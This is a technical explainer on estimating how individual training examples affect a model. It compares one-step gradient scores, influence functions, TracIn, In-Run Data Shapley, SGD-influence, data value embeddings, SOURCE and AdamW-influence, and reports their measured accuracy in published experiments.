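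The influence function used in practice is therefore already a compromise, but there is a wide range between the exact inverse Hessian and no Hessian at all. In the two-parameter example, damping of 1 is enough to make a slightly negative curvature harmless, and B still scores about 25 times as high as A. Damping leaves the information about steep directions almost intact, while dropping the Hessian altogether discards that information too.

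The argument about numerical error is stronger. Approximations to the inverse Hessian can be unstable, and outside convex problems it is hard to tell how wrong they are. These errors matter most in flat directions, which are also the directions that make B valuable. If an approximation put the curvature in B's direction at −0.5 instead of 1, B's influence score would be −1 instead of 0.5. The gradient dot product undervalues B by a large factor, but it doesn't require an estimate of curvature. Despite this bias, it can be the better choice when the available approximation is poor.

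Yang and colleagues also say that users of data scores mostly need to know whether an example helps or harms, and that the sign of the gradient dot product reliably indicates this even where its exact value is wrong. Example C shows that the sign can be wrong too. The claim is more plausible for badly mislabelled examples, whose gradients are likely to oppose the held-out gradient in many directions at once, so that reweighting the directions rarely changes the sign of the total. Yang and colleagues demonstrate it on toy data sets with flipped labels.

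The score can fail when a model is far from convergence, because its gradients are noisy and the held-out gradient may not yet point in a stable direction. An influence function computed from the same gradients would have the same weakness, so dropping the Hessian is not the cause. The influence function's assumption that training has reached a minimum would also be false.

Some evidence from hyperparameter tuning suggests that the identity matrix can be a good enough substitute for the inverse Hessian. Lorraine and colleagues tuned a 6,659-parameter network that altered the training images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Test accuracy was 92.6% without tuning, 94.1% with the identity, and 94.6% with three terms of the Neumann series. The identity alone achieved three quarters of the improvement from the three-term series. Conjugate gradients did no better than the identity and were unstable.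 Shaban and colleagues similarly found that differentiating through a few steps often worked about as well as differentiating through the whole run, in half the computing time.

However, mistakes matter less in tuning than in scoring data, because a tuning algorithm computes a new gradient after every adjustment and later updates can correct earlier errors. Someone who ranks a data set once and deletes the bottom tenth has no later updates to correct a wrong score.

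Lorraine and colleagues give another reason for using the identity. In a small network trained on house prices, the largest entries of the true inverse Hessian lay on its diagonal. A matrix with this property can still be far from a multiple of the identity. In the two-parameter example, the inverse Hessian is exactly diagonal, with entries of 0.01 and 1, and replacing it with the identity ranks the examples in the wrong order.

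### Short-horizon bias

Choosing a learning rate to minimize the loss one step ahead can leave a higher loss later in training. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied algorithms that choose a learning rate by simulating a few steps and measuring the loss. They began with a quadratic loss in 1,000 dimensions, with very different curvatures across dimensions and random noise in every gradient. A schedule that chose the learning rate and momentum to minimize the expected loss after the next step reached a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps. The best constant settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the final loss reached 4.25.

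The greedy schedule failed because it lowered the learning rate too soon. A lower rate quickly reduces the random movement along steep directions, which brings a large immediate drop in loss. It also nearly stops progress along flat directions, where each step gains little but the total gain over a long run is large. The better schedule kept the rate high for about 50 steps and then lowered it, with little early improvement in the steep directions.

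Wu and colleagues found the same bias in a small digit classifier. They compared a schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps with one tuned for the loss after 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the first schedule's training loss was more than a thousand times the second's, although their classification errors differed less drastically.

These results are about learning rates, so they are only indirect evidence about scores for training examples. In both cases, a one-step criterion undervalues slow gains along flat directions, as happens with B. But the learning-rate bias requires noise. Wu and colleagues show that the greedy schedule is optimal if the gradients are exact, or if curvature and noise are the same in every direction. The one-step score is wrong for A and B even without noise, so unequal curvature is enough to cause the problem.

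Minibatch noise probably makes one gradient step a worse substitute for the inverse Hessian. At any checkpoint, the latest minibatches have pushed the parameters some distance from where the full training set would put them, and in steep directions even a small displacement produces a large held-out gradient. An example that happens to push the parameters back will get a high one-step score, even though the next few ordinary updates would have corrected the displacement without it.

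Wu and colleagues suggest that looking a short way ahead might work if one of the two causes were removed. A good preconditioner (a matrix that rescales the gradient) could even out the curvature, or larger batches could reduce the noise. Rescaling by curvature brings a training example's one-step score closer to the influence function. Averaging the example's scores over several checkpoints would act like using larger batches, because the effects of recent noise would partly cancel.

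## Adding up one-step scores over a training run

A one-step score describes the model at one moment, but a training run uses each example at particular moments, with whatever parameters the model has by then. TracIn, the method that Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up the changes in held-out loss at those moments. Suppose that each update uses a single example $z_t$. The idealized score of an example $z$ is then

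$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[ L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \big].$$

Each term is a one-step score at the parameters and learning rate of that update. Summing over all examples counts every update exactly once, so the intermediate losses cancel and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_z \text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z) = L_{\text{val}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T).$$

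If training lowers the held-out loss from 4 to 3, the scores add up to exactly 1. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which gives the difference between two values of a function by adding up its slope along the way.

In practice an update uses a minibatch, and its members change the loss together. Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the exact change among them. The first-order estimate is easy to divide, because the update is an average of gradients:

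$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\, g_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^\top g_z(\theta_t).$$

These scores add up to the total loss reduction only approximately, because each term ignores curvature.

Computing this sum requires either the held-out data during training or the parameters from every step afterwards. The practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{CP}}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, g_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t_i})^\top g_z(\theta_{t_i}).$$

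The checkpoint approximation assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant over that interval. It also assumes that an example's gradient at the next checkpoint is close to its gradient at the step that used it. Saving a checkpoint after every epoch would satisfy the first assumption, but for CIFAR-10 Pruthi and colleagues used only every thirtieth checkpoint of a 270-epoch run.

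The checkpoint formula also gives scores to examples that the model never trained on. Pruthi and colleagues therefore also interpret the score as an estimate of the effect of training on $z$ once at each checkpoint. This estimate ignores the order of the data, which they consider an improvement in one sense, since another run would use a different order. But it leaves out information that matters to someone studying a particular single-epoch run.

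The choice of checkpoints matters too. In the digit classifier, scores from a single mid-training checkpoint matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approximation on a model with 70 million parameters. Its score measures how far an example moves the model towards its final parameters, rather than a change in loss. Checkpoint-based scores correlated with exact scores at 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 around step 10,000 and 0.95 around step 100,000. Checkpoint-based scores thus seem least reliable early in training, when most of the loss reduction happens.

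### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* provides a rule for dividing a minibatch's effect among its members. To find an example's Shapley value, put the members in random order and add them to the update one at a time. The value is the average change when that example joins, over all possible orders. This requires a utility for every subset $S$ of the minibatch, which the paper defines as the drop in held-out loss if the update used only $S$:

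$$U_t(S) = L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{val}}\Big(\theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_z(\theta_t)\Big).$$

Here $\eta_t$ includes the division by the batch size. The Shapley value of a sum of utilities is the sum of their Shapley values, so an example's score for the whole run is the sum of its scores for the individual updates.

To first order, $U_t(S)$ is a sum of gradient dot products, one for each member of $S$. Adding $z$ therefore changes the utility by $\eta_t\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g_z$ regardless of which examples are already in $S$, so averaging over the orders in which examples can be added gives the same value. Summing this value over the run gives TracIn again.

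The second-order formula given earlier also includes an interaction between each pair of examples in the minibatch. This interaction is counted when the later example of the pair is added. Each example is the later one in half of the possible orders, so the interaction is split equally between their scores. Copies in the same minibatch therefore lower each other's scores, as the two copies of A did.

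According to *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, an example with many copies in the training set therefore gets a lower score. But the formula only adds up pairs of examples in the same minibatch. With batches of 16 from a million examples, two particular copies have about a 0.0015% chance of sharing a minibatch in any given epoch. Otherwise, a copy affects the score only by changing $\theta_t$. After a model has learned from one copy, its gradient on the next is usually smaller.

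The ghost dot-product described earlier computes the first-order scores during the same backward pass that produces the minibatch gradient for the update. Computing the second-order scores takes one more backward pass, which makes training about half as fast. Both versions ran more than 30 times as fast as a direct implementation that computes each example's gradient separately. These formulas are for plain SGD. Ding and colleagues replace the training gradient with the optimizer's update when the model is trained with Adam.

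### Dividing credit and predicting removal

TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley divide the actual loss reduction in a training run among the examples used in it. An example can receive a large share even if the model would not have been much worse without it, as can happen when the training set contains duplicates of that example.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the held-out loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. The training set is two copies of an example with the same loss, and the model trains on one after the other with a learning rate of 0.9. The first copy moves the parameter to 0.9 and lowers the held-out loss from 0.5 to 0.005. The second moves it to 0.99 and lowers the loss to 0.00005.

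| | Credit in the idealized sum | Rise in final held-out loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 0.495 | 0.00495 |
| Second copy | 0.00495 | 0.00495 |
| Both copies | 0.49995 | 0.49995 |

Removing either copy leaves a run with one step, which ends at 0.9, so both have the same small removal effect. But the first copy receives a hundred times as much credit as the second. If the order were random, each would receive about 0.25 on average, roughly 50 times its removal effect. The two removal effects add up to only 2% of the total loss reduction.

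Pruthi and colleagues use duplicates as an argument against leave-one-out scores. The argument is reasonable if the aim is to divide a payment among the people who supplied the data, since someone should be paid for the improvement. If the aim is to find data that a developer can safely delete, the small effect of removing a duplicate is the correct measure, and the summed one-step scores are misleading.

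In-Run Data Shapley computes each subset's utility $U_t(S)$ from the parameters that the full data set produced. Defining a utility for every subset makes it look more like a counterfactual method than TracIn, and *Data Shapley in One Training Run* describes the sum of these utilities as the loss change if training had used only that subset. The two quantities can differ, because training on only that subset would have produced different parameters. In the example, the second copy alone has a utility of 0.00495, but training on it alone would lower the held-out loss by 0.495. Shapley values based on actual retraining would give each copy 0.25, whatever the order. In-Run Data Shapley scores do not compare complete runs, but they describe one particular model and require no retraining.

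### Following a contribution through later updates

Predicting the effect of removing an example requires accounting for how later updates change its contribution. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines an example's SGD-influence as the change in parameters caused by leaving it out of the run. The run without the example has the same starting parameters and otherwise identical minibatches.

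Suppose that the original run used $z$ once, at step $s$. Leaving it out shifts the parameters by $\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\, g_z(\theta_s)$ just after that step. As in unrolled differentiation, each later update multiplies this shift by approximately $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss at step $t$. Taking the inner product with the final held-out gradient gives the estimated effect of single-use removal:

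$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta'_T) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) \approx \frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\, g_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^\top (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, g_z(\theta_s).$$

If the run uses the example several times, its SGD-influence is approximately the sum of such terms.

A term in TracIn has no product of $(I - \eta H)$ factors, and it uses the held-out gradient at step $s$ instead of at the end. It therefore counts the immediate drop in loss in full, even if later updates undo it or would have achieved it anyway. In the duplicates example, the formula with these factors predicts the exact parameter shift, $-0.09$, for removing either copy. The first copy has a gradient of $-1$, and the one later update multiplies its contribution by $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The second copy has a gradient of $-0.1$ and no later update. The formula underestimates the rise in loss, giving 0.0009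 instead of 0.00495, because it treats the held-out loss as linear between the two final models.

Hara and colleagues compute the scores by working backwards from the last training step to the first. They start with $u = g_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$. At each step, they take the inner product of $u$ with the gradient of every example in the minibatch, then replace $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. One pass scores the whole training set, but each new held-out objective requires another pass.

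A GPT-2 small checkpoint takes about 0.5 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so storing one for every step of a 100,000-step run would take about 50 terabytes. As of 2024, the largest model for which Bae and colleagues knew of an exact calculation had 300,000 parameters.

On small problems with 200 training examples, Hara and colleagues compared the estimates with the parameter shifts from reruns. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between $-1$ and 1. For logistic regression, it was 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on tabular data, 0.45 on text and 0.45 on digits, compared with 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 for influence functions. Including the later updates helped, but the first-order approximation still left large errors in the estimates for the network.

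The theoretical guarantees are limited. For strongly convex losses, Hara and colleagues' error bound is larger than their upper bound on the effect, so an estimate of zero would have a smaller error bound. For other losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later derived a bound that does not grow with the length of the run, provided longer runs use smaller learning rates.

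### Data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues make the calculation reusable by separating out the part that does not depend on the held-out data. They call it the data value embedding:

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\, (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, g_z(\theta_s),$$

with the batch size again included in $\eta_s$. Once someone has stored these vectors, scoring the training set against a new query takes one gradient for the query and one inner product per training example.

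To avoid computing Hessians, they approximate each $H_t$ by the sum of $g_x g_x^\top$ over the examples $x$ in the minibatch. The embedding then follows from those of later examples:

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\, g_z(\theta_s) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{x \in B_t} \big( g_x(\theta_t)^\top g_z(\theta_s) \big)\, e_t(x).$$

The first term is the example's own step. Each later example subtracts a multiple of its embedding, and the multiple is larger when the two examples' gradients are long and similar. For instance, an early passage about quantum computing keeps less of its influence if the model is later trained on many more passages on the subject.

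The algorithm compresses each example's gradient during training, then runs the recursion backwards, layer by layer, once training is finished. It keeps one running matrix that summarizes all later examples, so it never has to compare every pair of examples. For Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile text collection, the backward stage processed 668 examples per second. An efficient implementation of influence functions, which has to recompute every training gradient on the final model, processed 42 per second. Both methods used about 170 gigabytes of disk space.

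The Hessian approximation can fail badly when the model fits later examples well. In the duplicates example, the second copy has a squared gradient of 0.01 but a curvature of 1. The recursion therefore removes almost none of the first copy's contribution and gives that copy an embedding of $-0.892$ instead of $-0.09$. The approximation works better for the cross-entropy loss of language models, particularly when the predicted probabilities match how often each token occurs. But the formula describes SGD, and Wang and colleagues use it to approximate Adam.

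### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, reduces the number of checkpoints instead. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that, within each, the Hessian and the example's gradient vary randomly around fixed averages $\bar H$ and $\bar g$. It also treats their variations at different steps as independent. Over a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, the long product of factors then simplifies to a matrix exponential:

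$$(I - \bar\eta \bar H)^K \approx \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H).$$

This matrix describes how much of an earlier contribution survives the segment. The contribution that the example makes during the segment, averaged over possible minibatch orders, is proportional to

$$\big(I - \exp(-\bar\eta K \bar H)\big)\, \bar H^{-1} \bar g.$$

SOURCE multiplies each segment's contribution by the survival matrices of all later segments, adds up the results, and takes the inner product with the final held-out gradient.

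The gradients of the earlier examples A and B lie along directions with curvatures 100 and 1. If we divide a run of 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 into two equal segments, practically none of the first segment's effect along A's direction remains after the second, while about 37% ($e^{-1}$) remains along B's. A plain sum over checkpoints would count both segments in full for both examples.

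With one segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function with damping $1/(\bar\eta K)$, so the training schedule determines the damping, which users otherwise have to choose by hand. With several segments, it can also handle a model that trains on one data set and then on another. To score data from the first stage, it computes the data's contribution during that stage and multiplies it by the survival matrix of the second stage.

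In their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the Hessians with EK-FAC, which makes the matrix exponential easy to compute. The calculation takes about six times as long as an influence function with the same approximation, or three times as long if it first averages the parameters within each segment. An earlier method, HyDRA, sets all the Hessians to zero, which removes the product but keeps the final held-out gradient. Bae and colleagues found that an accurate Hessian was important for predicting the results of retraining. SOURCE does not use an example's exact position within a segment, so it cannot distinguish two copies of an example a few steps apart in the same segment.

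### How influence changes during training

An example's immediate effect and how much of it survives both depend on when the model trains on it. Wang and colleagues used data value embeddings to estimate each training batch's influence on the final Pythia-410M model, divided by the learning rate. This influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. They attribute the initial peak to very large gradients, and the low stretch to later data that taught the model similar things.

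The low stretch also shows up in individual examples. When Wang and colleagues queried GPT-2 with a copy of a training passage about a military video game, the original ranked below a passage on the history of war after the first epoch. After the second and third epochs, the original ranked first.

These are estimates, not measurements of the effect of removing examples, but a data-selection experiment supports them indirectly. Choosing batches whose gradients matched the held-out gradient worked almost as well when done only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 as when done throughout training.

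Different kinds of data also help at different points in training. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* used a mathematical text as the held-out data and found that general web pages had a positive total value in the first few iterations. Their value soon became negative and then approached zero, while the contribution of scientific papers from arXiv was far larger than their share of the data. The researchers suggest that general text first teaches the model the basics of language, which it needs for any subject.

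An example can even switch from helping to harming during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned broad categories before narrow ones. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt once it began to tell mammals from birds. The researchers saw the same pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and tracked its loss on other items over time. They also removed examples for only short periods, and the effect was largest when influence was predicted to peak.

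Lee and colleagues sampled parameters near each checkpoint of Pythia language models and measured how the losses on different tokens varied together. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training, then hurt each other as the model learned to tell them apart. They warn that these opposite effects can cancel in a score summed over the whole run. The total may still be right, but an example with a total near zero could have mattered a great deal at two different stages.

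Nishida and colleagues found a broadly consistent shift across 18 Pythia training runs that differed in model size, starting parameters or data order. Literary texts moved the models more directly towards their final parameters early in training, and scientific and technical texts did so later. For most of the first 70,000 steps of training a 1.4-billion-parameter model, at most about 1% of examples pushed the parameters away from their final values, compared with 8% to 10% near the end. Distance between parameters is only a rough guide to loss, because a long move along a flat direction may hardly change the model's predictions.

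## How accuracy depends on learning rate, later training and optimizer

A one-step score covers only the next update, but people usually want to know how an example affects a model after many more. Wei and colleagues tested how well such scores predict longer training by comparing gradient dot products on a finished model with the results of further training, so their findings apply to a bare one-step score. Deng and colleagues studied single-use removal, using scores that follow an example's contribution through every later update. Their correlations therefore measure the accuracy of that longer calculation, not of a single step.

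### Gradient dot products and further training

Wei and colleagues used four tabular data sets. Two involve predicting a number (the strength of concrete and the energy efficiency of buildings), and two involve classification (credit applications from the company FICO, and Folktables, a set of US census records with people's incomes). For these, they used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units. They also tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the early language model BERT on SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative.

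Each model was trained further at a tenth of its original learning rate, with one example left out at a time. This was done for 100 examples in each tabular data set and 50 in each of the other two, and every continuation was repeated with 100 random orders of the data. BERT alone required 5,000 runs and about 1,000 GPU hours.

To leave an example out, they subtracted $1/n$ of its loss from the loss of every minibatch. This spreads the removal evenly over all updates, much as in the earlier derivation of the inverse Hessian from gradient steps. According to that derivation, the effect should at first be proportional to the gradient dot product, then approach the influence score as training continues.

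The tabular results fit the early part of this prediction. Gradient dot products were among the most accurate scores after a little further training, but their cosine similarity with the measured effects fell as training continued. The rate of decline varied between data sets. Wei and colleagues suggest that it depends on how far the model is from a minimum, since a more distant model soon leaves the region where its original gradients are a good guide. Dividing the dot products by the lengths of the gradients generally made the scores less accurate.

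The results for influence functions were less clear. Scores computed with conjugate gradients or LiSSA held steady or improved as training continued, but never became as accurate as the dot products at their best. On Folktables, the conjugate-gradient scores eventually became more accurate than the dot products, after the dot products had declined. Using the full Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix in LiSSA consistently made the scores less accurate. EK-FAC was at least as accurate as LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, but less accurate on the other three data sets.

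DataInf is called an influence function, but it behaved like the gradient dot product. Its cosine similarity with the dot product was typically above 0.95, and its accuracy also peaked early and then fell. It generally matched the effects of further training slightly better than the dot product did.

The choice of damping may partly explain why the influence functions fell short. Stopping after $K$ steps acts like damping of about $1/(K\eta)$, so the damping of 0.01 used in these experiments corresponds to about $100/\eta$ updates. On the FICO data, with a learning rate of 0.0001, that is a million updates, but further training lasted only about 15,000. Wei and colleagues also noticed that accuracy kept rising as they increased the damping, which moves an influence score closer to the dot product. However, damping can't be the whole explanation, because the influence functions also fell short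 on the concrete data, where 0.01 corresponds to about 3,300 updates, within the experiment's 4,000 or so.

Further training the tabular models with Adam gave broadly similar results, with two differences. On Folktables, the dot products were most accurate after a few epochs instead of at the start. On the concrete and energy data, the influence functions' accuracy rose and then fell.

For some data sets, subtracting the effect of continued training on the full data left an offset that was the same for all examples but changed from epoch to epoch. Wei and colleagues therefore measured each effect relative to the average over the left-out examples. This makes the measured effects average zero, so the comparison can't show whether a score puts the boundary between helpful and harmful examples in the right place.

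### Lower accuracy on images and text

All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, where the measured effects were also distributed differently. On the FICO and Folktables data, some examples helped and some harmed, with effects spread roughly symmetrically around zero. On SST-2, nearly all the effects were close to zero, with one or two large values at either end. The same two training sentences, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the most influence on almost every test sentence. When a few of the 50 effects are much larger than the rest, a score's cosine similarity depends mostly on whether it gets those few right.

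CIFAR-10 had a long tail of helpful examples and hardly any tail of harmful ones. This imbalance was stronger after 11 steps of further training than after one.

Random variation between runs also lowered the measured accuracy. On every data set, the best match between scores and effects improved as Wei and colleagues averaged over more random orders, especially for first-order scores and on SST-2. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 orders, so an experiment with fewer orders could support similar conclusions.

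The effects measured on SST-2 were meaningful, even though gradient scores predicted them poorly. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the examples they left out and checked whether further training could detect them. After one epoch, a randomly chosen flipped example looked more harmful than a randomly chosen correct one 99.5% of the time on SST-2, compared with 76% on FICO and 63% on Folktables.

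Even the better tabular results apply only to further training. On the Concrete and Energy datasets, the same scores had almost no correlation with the effects of leave-one-out retraining from scratch.

### Following an example through AdamW

An estimate of the effect of removing a single use of a training example must predict how the rest of the recorded run would have changed. Deng and colleagues divide the errors in such estimates into three kinds. *Config-level error* occurs when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one actually used. *Algorithm-level error* comes from approximations in the calculation, mainly the assumption that small changes have proportional effects. *System-level error* is the small rounding and hardware noise that also affects direct measurements.

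Using the training log, a formula can match a run's minibatches, their order and the learning rates. The optimizer is harder to match, because the SGD-influence formula, including Wang and colleagues' efficient version, assumes plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a version for AdamW, called AdamW-influence.

Suppose that example $z$ is one of $b$ examples in the minibatch at step $s$, and that we gradually reduce its weight in that update to zero. Let a dot mark the rate at which a quantity changes as we do so. At step $s$ the minibatch gradient changes by $\dot g_s = -g_z / b$. At later steps the example is no longer in the minibatch, but the parameters have shifted, so the gradient changes by $\dot g_t = H_t \dot\theta_t$. Leaving out Adam's correction for the first few updates, the changes then spread as follows:

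$$\dot m_t = \beta_1 \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, \dot g_t, \qquad \dot v_t = \beta_2 \dot v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t\, \dot g_t,$$

$$\dot\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t \omega)\, \dot\theta_t - \eta_t \left( \frac{\dot m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon} - \frac{m_t\, \dot v_t}{2\sqrt{v_t}\,(\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon)^2} \right).$$

All products and divisions are elementwise, except for the matrix product $H_t \dot\theta_t$. The constant $\omega$ is the weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. The last term describes how the example changes the step size through its effect on the average squared gradient. Without momentum, weight decay and the division by $\sqrt{v_t}$, the recursion reduces to the SGD-influence formula.

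Momentum spreads an example's effect over many updates. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, only a tenth of the example's gradient enters the next update, and the rest enters gradually over later ones. Ignoring curvature and changes in $v$, the optimizer has applied about 65% of the example's total contribution after ten updates. By the end of a run, it has applied only 10% of the contribution of an example in the final minibatch, but about 89% for one from 20 updates earlier. SGD-influence assumes the full contribution is applied at once, so it overestimates the effect of the most recent examples.

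AdamW-influence needs about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence, because it tracks changes in $m$ and $v$ as well as in the parameters. It also can't use the random projections that compress gradients in other methods, because those projections mix parameters that AdamW scales separately. Deng and colleagues instead run the calculation on a random subset of the parameters. For language models, they average the results from ten subsets.

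### Learning rate and the number of later updates

Deng and colleagues compared both formulas' estimates with the measured effects of single-use removals in four settings. They trained a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They also continued the pretraining of GPT-2 on 512 Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 512 instructions with answers. The runs were short, with 48 to 78 updates each. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects, across 200 removed examples for the digit classifiers and 50 for the language models.

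| Model, trained with AdamW | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | $10^{-2}$ | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| | $10^{-6}$ | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| MNIST convolutional network | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
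| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Modelling the optimizer correctly raised the correlation in every row. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, it rose from 0.480 to 0.842. Deng and colleagues also trained the digit classifiers with SGD, to test whether AdamW-influence was more accurate regardless of the optimizer. SGD-influence then did better, with a correlation of 0.707 for the MLP at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, compared with 0.047 for AdamW-influence.

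An example's true effect may also depend on the optimizer. Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values by repeatedly retraining a model on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.058. But such estimates are noisy, and without comparing repeated estimates for the same optimizer, it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the change of optimizer.

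For the MLP, the learning rate mattered even more than the optimizer. The correlation of AdamW-influence rose from 0.205 to 0.786 as the learning rate fell from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, but this was partly because the model learned less. Each AdamW update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, and the run had 78 updates. At $10^{-5}$, no parameter could move much more than 0.0008 in total, so the network had probably barely begun to learn. At $10^{-3}$, the rate that Deng and colleagues used when they trained the same network to select data, the estimates were poor even with the correct optimizer.

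The figures for GPT-2 are more encouraging, because $10^{-5}$ is a realistic learning rate for continuing to train a language model. The Llama results are harder to interpret, because the learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 updates but the run had only 64, so the rate never reached the values in the table.

The effect of the learning rate also depends on the length of the run. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-2 runs on 512 and 1,024 longer passages, which took 48 and 96 updates. Doubling the run cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$.

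Within a single run, accuracy also depended on how many updates followed an example's use. Deng and colleagues ranked the examples within each minibatch and found that AdamW-influence became steadily more accurate for minibatches closer to the end of training. For the last few minibatches, the correlation was almost perfect at all three learning rates they compared, from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$. The low overall correlation for the MLP at $10^{-3}$ therefore comes mainly from examples used many updates before the end of training.

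With no later updates, the formula only has to estimate how removing one of 64 examples from the minibatch changes a single AdamW update. The change to the gradient is small, so a first-order estimate is very close, which agrees with the correlation of 0.999 that Ding and colleagues found for explicit single updates with Adam. Once training continues, the run without the example computes every later gradient at slightly different parameters. The formula uses the Hessian to estimate how the gradient differs, which is exact only if the gradient is linear in the parameters. Each update therefore adds an error, and later updates carry it forward along with the example's real effect. A larger learning rate makes each new error bigger, and a longer run adds more of them.

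After correcting for the optimizer, Deng and colleagues traced most of the remaining error in the MLP to the estimated shift in the parameters, and little of it to treating the held-out loss as linear. Using the right optimizer matters most for short-horizon scores, since the wrong one accounted for the largest share of the original error at low learning rates and near the end of training, where later updates caused the least error.

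### Estimating how large the error is

Measuring the error for one example exactly requires rerunning training without it, so Deng and colleagues derived a proxy that uses only the original run. For parameter $i$, the new error at step $t$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t \left( \frac{\|\dot\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}} + \frac{\big[H_t \dot\theta_t\big]_i^2}{v_{t,i}} \right).$$

The $\|\dot\theta_t\|^2$ term arises because the Hessian changes as the parameters move, which happens with any optimizer. The other term comes from the squared gradients in Adam's denominator. Summing these errors over all updates after an example is used gives a proxy for the error in the example's estimated parameter shift. Computing this proxy takes one additional Hessian-vector product per update.

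Deng and colleagues tested the proxy by retraining both digit classifiers without each of 4,992 examples in turn, at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. The Spearman correlation between the proxy and the actual size of the error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

Some of that correlation is expected, because both terms grow with the square of the example's estimated effect on the parameters. An example with twice the effect has about four times the error, so its relative error doubles. The examples that appear to move the model most therefore have the largest relative errors. The proxy can flag such examples, but it can't correct their scores, because it gives the size of the error without its direction. It also measures error in the parameters, not in the held-out loss.

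### How far ahead to look

A score that accurately predicts the effect of the next update may still poorly predict the effect of further training. In the two-parameter example, a one-step score correctly ranked example C as helpful, but repeated training on C became harmful at the sixth step. A longer horizon would reveal this harm and is closer to the outcome people care about, but it adds approximation error.

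Deng and colleagues tested this trade-off by choosing training data with different horizons. At each update they drew a batch of candidates and scored each one by its estimated effect $K$ steps later:

$$s_t^{(K)}(z) = g_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^\top\, \dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z).$$

They then trained on the candidates with the highest scores. With $K = 0$, the score is a one-step score adjusted for AdamW. With larger $K$, the recursion carries each candidate's effect through later updates, although the held-out gradient still comes from the current model.

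Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST MLP for 20 epochs, keeping 32 of every 64 candidates, and tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The horizon with the lowest test error was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 steps at $10^{-3}$ and 25 steps at $10^{-4}$. They attribute this to the smaller error per step at low learning rates, which lets the calculation cover more steps before errors dominate.

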